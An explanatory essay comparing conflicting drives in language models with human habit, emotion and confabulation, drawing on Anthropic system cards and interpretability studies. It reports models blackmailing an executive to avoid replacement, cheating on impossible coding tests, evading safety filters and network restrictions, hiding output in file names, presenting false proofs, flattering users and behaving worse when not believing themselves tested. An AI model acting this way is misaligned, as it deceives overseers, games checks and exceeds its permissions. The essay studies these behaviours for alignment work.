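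Writing 48 over and over in its working, and objecting each time, did nothing to earn the model more reward. If its goal had been to earn reward, and it had known that 48 would earn it, it could have worked out 24 and calmly submitted 48.

The possibility that one part of the model had different information is harder to rule out. The oracle's description sounds like a false belief about the triangle, which could conflict with the algebra much as a false belief about the bottle might conflict with what Rozin's subjects had seen. One test would be to ask the model for twice the area. If it had stored a false fact, it might answer 96, but if it had stored only a tendency to write 48 at the end of this problem, the false number should have less effect on its answer to the new question.

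The evidence from inside the model is limited, since Anthropic describes tracing only this one transcript. An oracle's description can also sound right and still be wrong, because a model writes it. Weakening the feature and checking whether the model then wrote 24 would be a more direct test, but the system card does not describe such a test.

### Thrashing in a later model

Anthropic saw the same thrashing while training a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates that this occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave its intended answer, but it occasionally gave up and submitted an empty one, such as a list with no items.

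Anthropic also revised its explanation, and now suspects that the broader cause is memorised sequences of text. Wrong answer keys did not explain every case, because the model also thrashed over things like variable names in code. It would try to write one name and repeatedly write another.

This makes a stored response the most likely explanation for thrashing in general. A variable name is only a label, so it is hard to see how a false belief or rival goal would make a model keep writing the wrong one. A familiar sequence could, just as someone who has moved may start writing their old address. This resembles habitual control, except that Opus 4.6 did not stop even though it could state that its response was wrong.

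Neither Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) nor its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has a section on answer thrashing. The behaviour may have become even rarer, but the missing sections are weak evidence of that because it was already rare in Mythos Preview.

### Whether distress caused the thrashing

Opus 4.6 wrote as if it were distressed, and Anthropic found that a feature representing panic and anxiety was active when the model thrashed. A feature for admitting one's own mistakes was active in many of the same transcripts, and a feature for frustration was active in some. One natural interpretation is that the model panicked and lost control of its answer.

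However, the panic feature was also active during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. If thrashing occurred in roughly 0.03% of transcripts, the panic feature's activity was more than ten times as common, although the two estimates may not count quite the same things. The frustration feature also responded to ordinary difficulty. In one example, it was active while Opus 4.6 tried to evaluate an integral, I, and every method led back to I = I, but the model did not thrash.

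The best evidence about timing comes from Mythos Preview, whose internal activity Anthropic averaged over 40 examples of thrashing. Activity associated with being stubborn, obstinate and outraged jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity associated with being safe, content and calm did the opposite. Since the change began with the first wrong answer, the emotion-related activity looks more like a response to the error than its cause. It could still have made the thrashing last longer, and averages can hide examples in which the order was different.

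Anthropic did not see this kind of distress when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests, and expects it to be rare outside training. In about 2,400 test conversations, the model scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for signs of conflict between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Another Claude model did the scoring, and it may have missed conflicts that did not appear in the text.

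### Finding emotions in a network

Emotion-related activity can affect what a model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories and calculated:

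emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all emotions

A vector here is a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity. Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common, such as characters and a plot. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors seem to represent more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers gave the model a sentence about taking a painkiller for back pain and changed only the dose. The activity of the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

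Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affected the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

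These correlations could arise without the vectors influencing anything, so the researchers used activation editing, strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model runs without changing anything it has learned. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means the model would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally.

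### How desperation affects blackmail and cheating

The same team also tested for worse behaviour than odd preferences. In one test, the model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the chief technology officer, who is in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail him. They had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario.

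In another test, the model had to write computer code that passed a set of checks, one of which was impossibly strict. For example, the code had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times as fast as Python's built-in method. The model could admit that this was impossible, or it could cheat. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so it could write code that checked that the first few numbers followed this pattern and then used a formula for the total. Such code would pass the checks but could give a wrong answer for other lists.

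The table shows how often the model did each of these things. Each edit was 5% of the typical strength of the model's activity.

| Edit to the model's activity | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Strengthen "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Weaken "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Strengthen "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Weaken "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers greatly weakened "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they greatly strengthened it. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so an emotion's effect does not depend simply on whether it is pleasant.

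When the researchers strengthened "desperate" in the list task, the model cheated, but its writing was composed, with no clear sign of desperation. When they weakened "calm", it interrupted itself in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. So a model's text can reveal little about what is influencing it.

Editing shows that the vectors can change behaviour, but not how much they influence an unedited model. The team therefore also ran six versions of the blackmail test 50 times each without editing. Versions that produced more blackmail also tended to produce more "desperate" activity, even before the model began to respond. The relationship was imperfect and based on only six versions, but it suggests that this activity influences behaviour in unedited models too.

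Anthropic describes similar patterns in Mythos Preview. In one case, a tool that the model needed to answer a simple question returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. Activity linked to frustration peaked early, while activity linked to desperation built up more slowly. In another case, the model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. Desperation activity rose as the model failed and fell when it decided to prove only a trivial version. The model then confidently presented an incorrect proof. In some cases, desperation activity increased just before the model cheated. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often desperation leads to bad behaviour.

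### What kind of part desperation is

"Desperate" activity promotes different actions in different situations, making the model write a threatening email in one test and misleading code in another. In the blackmail test, the model worded the email carefully so that it could deny making a threat. A stored response, which a cue triggers automatically, would not adapt to the situation like this.

No single outcome explains both the blackmail and the cheating, although that adaptability might suggest that the activity represents a goal. The blackmail was meant to keep the assistant running, and the cheating was meant to pass a test. The scenario or the task had already supplied each aim, and desperation seems to have changed how far the model would go to achieve it.

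It is more like κ in Robinson and Berridge's equation for wanting, which represents the brain's current state and can change a cue's pull without new learning. Here, a change in the model's current state makes it more likely to choose an extreme option despite its restraint. This is a competition between influences on the model, neither of which needs to be an agent with its own aims.

Blackmail increased when the researchers strengthened "angry" slightly. When they strengthened it a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the officer with. A model trying to avoid replacement should have kept the secret, so strong anger seems to have made this one less sensitive to what its actions would achieve. Researchers use the devaluation test to check for the same kind of insensitivity in rats.

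The 847 attempts with the broken tool also suggest that the model was pursuing a goal, since it kept inventing new methods, such as hiding its output in file names. This is not conclusive, because Pflüger's frog also switched methods. But if the model had a goal, it was probably to answer the user's question. It pursued its assigned task for too long, which does not require a hidden part with a different goal.

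Emotions also affect how the model treats people. Strengthening "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to agree with false claims. When one prompt came from someone who believed their paintings predicted the future, the unedited model politely questioned the belief, but the model encouraged it when "loving" was strengthened. Weakening "loving" made the reply blunter. The same activity can therefore contribute to both kindness and flattery, so it is hard to call that activity a bad part of the model.

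### When the model treats a conversation as a test

Another experiment on Opus 4.6 shows a conflict over information. Anthropic measured how the model's activity differed between prompts describing a simulated test conversation and prompts describing an ordinary one. It then weakened that difference while other AI systems tried to provoke bad behaviour.

After edits to its network, Opus 4.6 was less likely to say it was being tested, and it behaved moderately worse, becoming more willing to help people with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from a service's operator. Random edits of the same kind had much smaller effects, so disturbing the network was not enough by itself to explain the change. In separate tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad behaviour stayed close to zero.

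Anthropic suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model recognises misuse. Without that information, the same goal of avoiding harm could lead it to accept a request it would otherwise have refused. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that the model was hiding a bad goal and behaving well only because it thought someone was watching. To show that the model had a different goal, researchers would need evidence that it used the absence of observers to pursue some outcome of its own.

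### Characters inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a language model represents desperation because representing people's feelings helps it predict what they will write next in a story or an online argument. A desperate character, for example, makes different choices from a calm one. Developers later train the model to act as an assistant, which is in some ways another character, and the model can use what it learned about people to generate that character's behavior.

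Comparing the model before and after this later training supports the idea. The emotion vectors responded in broadly similar ways in both versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The later training made responses more brooding and reflective, and less playful or spiteful. It also reduced the model's preference for unsafe activities. So the training seems to have adjusted emotional patterns that were mostly already there.

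Training can also change which character a model plays. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers at OpenAI then linked this broad misbehaviour to features that represent personas, or types of character, and found that they could increase or reduce it by editing these features.

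A stored response to requests for code cannot explain malicious answers about other subjects. A persona seems closer to a different goal, since a villain in a story usually wants something, but a model can imitate how a villain talks without pursuing a villain's aims across conversations. The evidence therefore fits a competition between features that promote different characters. To show that the model pursues a goal when it acts as the villain, researchers would need something like a devaluation test for its bad advice.

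In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues found competing influences in a much simpler network, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers could redirect it by editing its activity.

### Knowing what to do and doing something else

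In the triangle problem, Opus 4.6 reasoned correctly and then wrote something else. Models can also fail to act on their reasoning when no memorised answer is involved. Schmied and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models playing simple games of chance often described a good strategy that included trying options they had little information about. The models then chose whichever option had given the best rewards so far. This looks like a general tendency to favour what has already worked, which the correct reasoning failed to overcome. It doesn't suggest a separate goal, since both the strategy and the choice were ways to win. These models were also much less capable than those of 2026.

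Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it is aware these actions cross a line while it takes them. If that is right, telling the model that such actions are wrong would not be enough to stop it, because it already has that information.

These actions are also unlikely to be stored responses, because they serve the task at hand. The most natural explanation is that the model has learned two goals, to complete the task and to stay within limits, and that the first sometimes outweighs the second. Similarly, people sometimes break a speed limit to arrive on time, even though they know the limit and may even approve of it.

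Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about Opus 5. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service without permission. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and was not pursuing an independent goal. This is the company's assessment of its own model, but it would be easy to test by recreating the situation and cancelling the task halfway through. A model that was only trying to complete the task should then stop trying to get past the restriction.

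### How far the comparison with brains goes

A language model has nothing like the innate circuits that train the cortex in Byrnes's theory. Pretraining adjusts the strengths of connections across the whole network, and later training adjusts many of the same connections. The ability to do algebra and the tendency to write 48 both come from training and may depend on some of the same connections.

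Answer thrashing is not much like the behavior of the pigeons that lost food by pecking, because the model had been rewarded for writing 48, while the pigeons had never been rewarded for pecking. It is more like a conflict between habit and planning, where both ways of choosing come from the same history of reward.

Hunger also has no obvious equivalent, because Opus 4.6 has no body and its reward for the triangle problem came from an answer key outside the network. A person who keeps making the same mistake will usually begin to unlearn it, whereas ordinary use does not change a model's connections once training ends. Opus 4.6 could repeatedly identify 48 as wrong, but doing so could affect only the text it was working on.

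Pretraining could play part of the role that evolution plays in animals, since it gives a model responses, such as the emotional patterns in Sonnet 4.5, before any later training. But pretraining ends before the later stages begin, whereas a person's brainstem keeps making them hungry during a diet.

The emotional patterns may also work differently from human emotions. When a person is frightened, hormones and a racing heart can keep them on edge after the threat has gone. In the model, Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that stored the assistant's emotional state. The patterns mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point. The model can still behave consistently because it can access its activity from earlier parts of the conversation, which a brain cannot do. The researchers stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

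The similarity between how a desperate model acts and how a desperate person acts is weak evidence that the two work alike. The model learned from a lot of writing about desperate people, so we would expect some resemblance even if its internal processes were completely different. A rat that fails a devaluation test is better evidence about human habits in this respect, because it didn't learn its behavior from human writing.

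*how emotions affect llms*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. It describes the methods as more promising, because researchers can inspect every component of a language model, even though they do not yet understand how the components work together. They can also repeat an experiment exactly. Sofroniew and colleagues could give a model the same emails many times and change only how strongly one pattern was active, whereas nobody could have repeated Darwin's encounter with the puff adder after erasing his memory of the first strike and slightly reducing his fear.

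## Whether stated intentions show what the agent wants

If we call a craving the faulty part of a smoker, we assume that the part that talks about quitting has the right goal. That assumption seems safe with smoking, but people are sometimes wrong about why they act, and they can sincerely endorse goals that are worse than their impulses. The assumption is even riskier with language models, because developers also train what the models say about themselves.

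### Explanations that people invent

Some of the clearest evidence comes from patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand and usually cannot speak.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known experiment with one such patient. His left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so it could not have known why he chose the shovel. But when the experimenter asked him to explain his choices, he replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that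 you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving an invented explanation without intending to deceive. The hand's choice was sensible for snow and served no goal involving chicken sheds, so anyone who relied on the patient's explanation would have misunderstood it.

These demonstrations come from a few unusual patients, so they do not show how often people confabulate. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that recent studies question the textbook account of split brains, although they confirm that the operation divides visual perception. It describes patients who have decided what to wear and then find one hand reaching for something else. They regard this as an annoying movement and do not report a second personality. They may be right, but their judgement comes from the half of the brain that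 produces speech, which also produced the wrong explanation for the shovel.

Petter Johansson and colleagues found something similar in people with intact brains. They showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three pairs he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps. Other researchers have since found this "choice blindness" in consumer and moral choices.

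*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* adds that 70% of the swaps were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Others mentioned features missing from the photograph in their hand, perhaps because they remembered why they had chosen the other one, so the rate of invented reasons is probably lower than 87%. But *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between real and swapped choices in how certain, specific and emotional people's reasons were, so a listener could not easily have told which reasons were false.

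Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but say nothing. They asked 41 people which of two photographs had the higher beauty rating, and in eight of 30 trials a computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. People mentioned 56% of these swaps at the time. When the experimenters later explained the swaps and showed them all 30 pairs, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones. Their pupils had also widened more after a swap, even when they did not mention it.

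Ten people never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they knew they had not chosen. In a second experiment with faces, people also noticed swaps without reporting them.

This result shows that a false explanation can have two very different causes. The split-brain patient could not have given the right answer however the experimenter put the question, whereas many of Grassi's participants could have, and did once it was clear that the experimenter wanted to know. The result doesn't show that Johansson's participants had noticed the swaps, because a computer error is easier to suspect than a card trick, and eight swaps are easier to spot than three.

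### When an impulse is better than a principle

Even if a person describes their conflict accurately, we still need a reason to take the side they endorse. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an influential one. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguishes a desire to do something from a desire about one's own desires. To understand her patients, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving without wanting it to make her take the drug. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

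Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins, he is moved by a desire he does not want to be moved by, so his will is not free. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same two desires but does not care which one wins. On this account, we should side with the addict's wish to abstain because he has made it his own.

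Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a second-order volition is just another desire, and it is not obvious why it should count as what the person really wants. A third-order desire could support it, but that desire would need support too. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and said that a person can end it by committing decisively to one of the conflicting desires. Watson found this arbitrary, since if a commitment can settle the matter at the second level, it could presumably have settled it at the first.

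The origins of second-order desires strengthen the objection. A man may want to be rid of a harmless desire only because his neighbours taught him to be ashamed of it, and that shame is as much a product of his history as the desire is.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to argue that the side of themselves that a person endorses can be the worse one. Huck, a boy in the slave-owning American South, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from the woman who owns him, and this troubles his conscience so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white. He then despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

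By Frankfurt's standard, Huck resembles the unwilling addict, since he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he helps Jim for a good reason, even though he does not recognise it as one. During their weeks together, Jim has told Huck about his hopes and fears, and Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he never concludes that helping him is right.

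This reading requires Huck's sympathy to be more than a fixed response, such as a reluctance to say the words that would betray Jim. The novel supports this. When the men decide to search the raft anyway, Huck begs them to come and help his sick family, and acts so evasively that they conclude there is smallpox on board and hurry away. He invents a new method as soon as the first one fails, which suggests that some part of him is trying to keep Jim free. That part also draws on better information than his principles, which he learned from people who had never listened to Jim.

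When Huck thinks about whether to turn Jim in, he feels guiltier about helping him, because the only moral ideas he can reason with are those he was brought up on. One could still say that he does not really endorse turning Jim in, if endorsement means what he would conclude after ideal reflection. That may well be true, but then we cannot learn what he endorses by asking him.

Endorsement may matter for another reason, even if it does not make a goal right. The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasises that people use plans to coordinate their actions over time and with each other. A smoker who has decided to quit can throw away her cigarettes, book an appointment and ask a friend to complain if she lights up. Her craving may influence her just as strongly, but it is not a plan that she and other people can coordinate around, so the goal we can work with to help her is the one she endorses.

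This is a good reason to take endorsed goals seriously, but it does not always favour the principle a person states. Earlier in the novel, Huck promises Jim not to tell on him. If what matters is what others can hold Huck to, Jim has a claim on him too. The argument also applies equally to bad plans, which people can announce, organise and keep to for years.

### What a model said about its own conflict

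Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed the model in three separate conversations about its preferences and moral status. The interviews covered answer thrashing, in which the model kept writing an answer it had worked out to be wrong. The model described this as perhaps a uniquely plausible source of bad experience. In one conversation, it argued that if it has any experience at all, knowing what is right and being unable to act on it could be a form of suffering.

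Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's perspective, and says that Opus 4.6 made the same point. The instances had no memory of their training, so they could not have been recalling an episode of thrashing. Anthropic had also shown some of them drafts of its report on the model or of the document describing the model's intended values. The argument about suffering may be sound, but a philosopher who had read a description of thrashing could have made it too.

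The same instance described thrashing as something external overriding the model's own computation. This description treats the algebra as the model and the wrong answer as foreign to it, but training the same network produced both. We should side with the algebra because its answer is correct, which anyone can check. That reason would hold even if the model had identified with the wrong answer.

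Anthropic found a similar division in other tests, where Opus 4.6 regularly distinguished its core values from guardrails it treated as external. In one conversation, it complained that some constraints protect the company from liability more than they protect users. This sounds like Frankfurt's addict disowning a desire, but Anthropic trained both the values and the guardrails. The complaint could still be true, but checking it would require studying what the constraints do for users.

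### What models choose when they have to do the work

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and researchers have begun to compare the two in language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then tell it that it controls a trolley and ask what it would do. A mismatch looks like evidence that the model's stated preferences are not its real ones.

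The mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that most tests force a choice between two options, so a model with no real preference still has to pick. When models could stay neutral about abstract values, their stated rankings matched their forced choices in scenarios much better. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many answered "depends" or "equal preference" every time, and the correlation between stated rankings and scenario choices fell to around zero or below. Some of the apparent mismatch therefore comes from forcing indifferent models to choose.

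Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice in an imaginary trolley case is still only a statement. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the chosen one. In one experiment, a model could do a set of items or twice as many items of the same kind. The items were either tedious, such as converting temperatures to Celsius, or creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required outputs of the same length, models usually chose the smaller set more often for the tedious tasks. This tendency was stronger in more capable models, although developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

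In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Asking a model whether it values honesty would not reveal this, because the model could tell the truth whenever someone asks it an awkward question, and sincerely describe itself as honest, while steering towards questions that are easier to answer.

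Choices also have problems as evidence of what a model wants. Several models were strongly biased towards the first or second option because of its position, and the researchers had to correct for this. Nearly every model also preferred what the researchers called leisure questions, but the researchers had written these by working backwards from texts that models produce when free to write anything. A model may pick such a question because the answer is the kind of text it is most likely to write, which would be closer to a habit than a goal. Having to do the chosen task is also supposed to give the model a stake in its choice, as money does for a person, but this works only if the model cares which task it does.

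Consistent preferences also don't have to influence what a model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, including policies and the fates of animals. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted about 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. However, Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman's attempt to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, which had no reliable effect. If a person said they cared about an outcome but made no extra effort to bring it about, we would doubt how much they cared.

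### Whether models can look inside themselves

A hungry person can feel their hunger, while everyone else has to infer it from their face or what they say. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains why it matters for language models. If an outsider could work out everything in a model's report about itself by reading the same text, the report is a guess about the model, even though it is written in the first person.

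One test of whether language models can introspect used temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) described a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, and considered this a minimal case of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) then found that a model asked to write a crazy sentence often reported a high temperature when the real one was low. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. They seem to have based their answers on how the sentence read.

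*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews more encouraging evidence. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But models' judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. And when researchers planted hints about the answer to a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

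A more direct test is to change a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that a "thought" might be injected, then sometimes added the activity pattern for a concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it as related to text in capital letters, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. Other models did this too, but less often.

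But a model could pass by detecting that something is unusual, without knowing that anyone has altered its activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported injections in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference between the two. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models, which may do better.

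Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt gives it evidence for Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured which belief was stronger inside the model and found that the model could predict the result, which they took as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial codes for pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome". With three possible results, guessing would be right about a third of the time. For one measure in the model Gemma, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 48%. A model can therefore seem to detect which of its beliefs is stronger when the result can be predicted from the names alone.

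### What a model could say but does not

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. For each stage of the network, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect what the model went on to write, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this stage)

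Applying J to the activity at that stage, followed by the network's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The average picks out activity that the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than activity that leads to a word in only one.

The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into two parts, and the part that matched these word patterns made up only about 6–7% of the representation's variation. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one of the two parts with that of a different concept before it answered. Replacing the smaller part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the larger part.

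Another experiment resembles the split-brain studies. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the word pattern for "Spanish" in the model with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model's reports and its writing depended on different representations of the passage's language, so the reports did not show what controlled the writing.

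The researchers also reproduced something like choice blindness. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they began its answer with the option it had rejected and let it continue. It argued for that option in 88% of cases and never argued for the one it had preferred. When they began its answer with a factual error, or with a preference that plainly did not fit the person described, it argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time.

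Immediately after the forced choice, however, the word "BUT" was much more prominent in the model's activity than in that of a version from before its assistant training. This resembles what happened with Grassi's participants, whose pupils widened at a swap they did not mention. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not test whether this activity affected the model's behavior, but it gives a reason to doubt that the model had simply changed its mind.

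A model can also be ready to say something that it has learned to hide. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 most prominent in its representations even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden aim. The method will miss some conflicts, though. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass these representations, as the Spanish writing did, leaving the model with nothing to report.

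### Which side to support

A self-report is most useful when the speaker has information that others lack and some reason to share it. A smoker who says she has wanted to quit for years is telling us something we could not learn by watching her smoke. She may be wrong about why she smokes, just as people who report no fear may still react to a threat, but she can still be right about what she hopes to achieve. We can also check whether her statement predicts her behavior, such as whether she keeps her appointment at the clinic.

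How much her endorsement should count also depends on who is affected. Smoking mostly affects her own life, so her considered view deserves a lot of weight even if her doctor disagrees. Huck's principle was about what should happen to Jim, and believing it sincerely didn't entitle Huck to decide that. Most of what people ask AI systems to do also affects someone else.

When a model's words and choices agree, they are better evidence of its goal than either alone, especially if it keeps making those choices when nobody has asked about its values. Even then, we would know only what the model is pursuing, not whether the goal is good. If a model says it values honesty but avoids questions with unwelcome answers, its developers should strengthen the honesty because people need true answers, and the model's endorsement adds little to that reason. Always strengthening the stated goal would be a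 mistake, since it would have made Huck hand Jim over. If a model states a harmful rule but hesitates to follow it, its developers should look closely at the hesitation before training it away.

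## Ways to control an agent whose parts conflict

A smoker who has decided to quit can try to lose the craving, resist it, stay away from cigarettes or settle for smoking only on Saturdays. AI developers have similar options. They can correct the training that produced an unwanted tendency, weaken the tendency while the model runs, keep the model out of situations that trigger it, or change how the model weighs it against other tendencies. These remedies require different knowledge about the part causing the trouble, and some stop working if the agent can anticipate them.

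### Correcting what trained the part

The obvious remedy for Claude Opus 4.6's trouble with the triangle is to correct the answer key, which rewarded the model for writing 48 when the area was 24. Developers first have to find the wrong entries, and they can look for answer thrashing, in which a model keeps contradicting its own answer. Anthropic often saw it on problems with wrong labels, so it is a reason to check the key. Correcting the key would not help with the variable names that a later model kept getting wrong, because wrong keys did not explain those errors.

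A corrected key stops rewarding 48 but may leave the old tendency in place. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the algebra added 4 to the score for "24" and the stored answer added s to the score for "48". Suppose s has reached 6, so the model usually writes 48. Retraining could bring s back to 0. Or it could leave s at 6 and teach the model a new tendency, c, that adds 6 to the score for "24":

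p(24) = σ(4 + c − s)

Either way, the model now writes 24 about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from its answers to this problem which change happened. But if c depends on the exact wording used in retraining, rewording the problem could switch c off and make the model write 48 again.

Exposure therapy seems to leave an old fear in place similarly, which is why the fear can return. To find out whether retraining removed a model's tendency to write "48" or only masked it, developers could reword the problem, or check whether the feature that promotes writing "48" is still active while the model reads the problem. They could also reward "48" again a few times. If retraining had only masked the tendency, it should come back faster than it first appeared.

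Retraining can reduce a model's bad behaviour more than editing its activations does. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compares the two methods on a model that handles images and text and had begun to misbehave after narrow training. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misbehaviour most, and activation editing reduced it moderately. The comparison measures only behaviour, so it cannot show whether retraining removed the cause.

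Some evidence suggests that training changes a model's internal processing as well as its output. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6's features at several stages of training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in tasks that tested whether the model was honest about what it didn't know. Features for scepticism about the supernatural became more active in tests of whether it would agree with a user's unsupported claims. But an honest tendency can grow stronger without a dishonest one growing weaker.

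Retraining can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of either sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) or hallucination (making things up), then tried to get them to help with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied 8% of the time after the sycophancy examples and 61% of the time after the hallucination examples. Developers who correct one fault with new training data therefore need to check whether the data introduced others.

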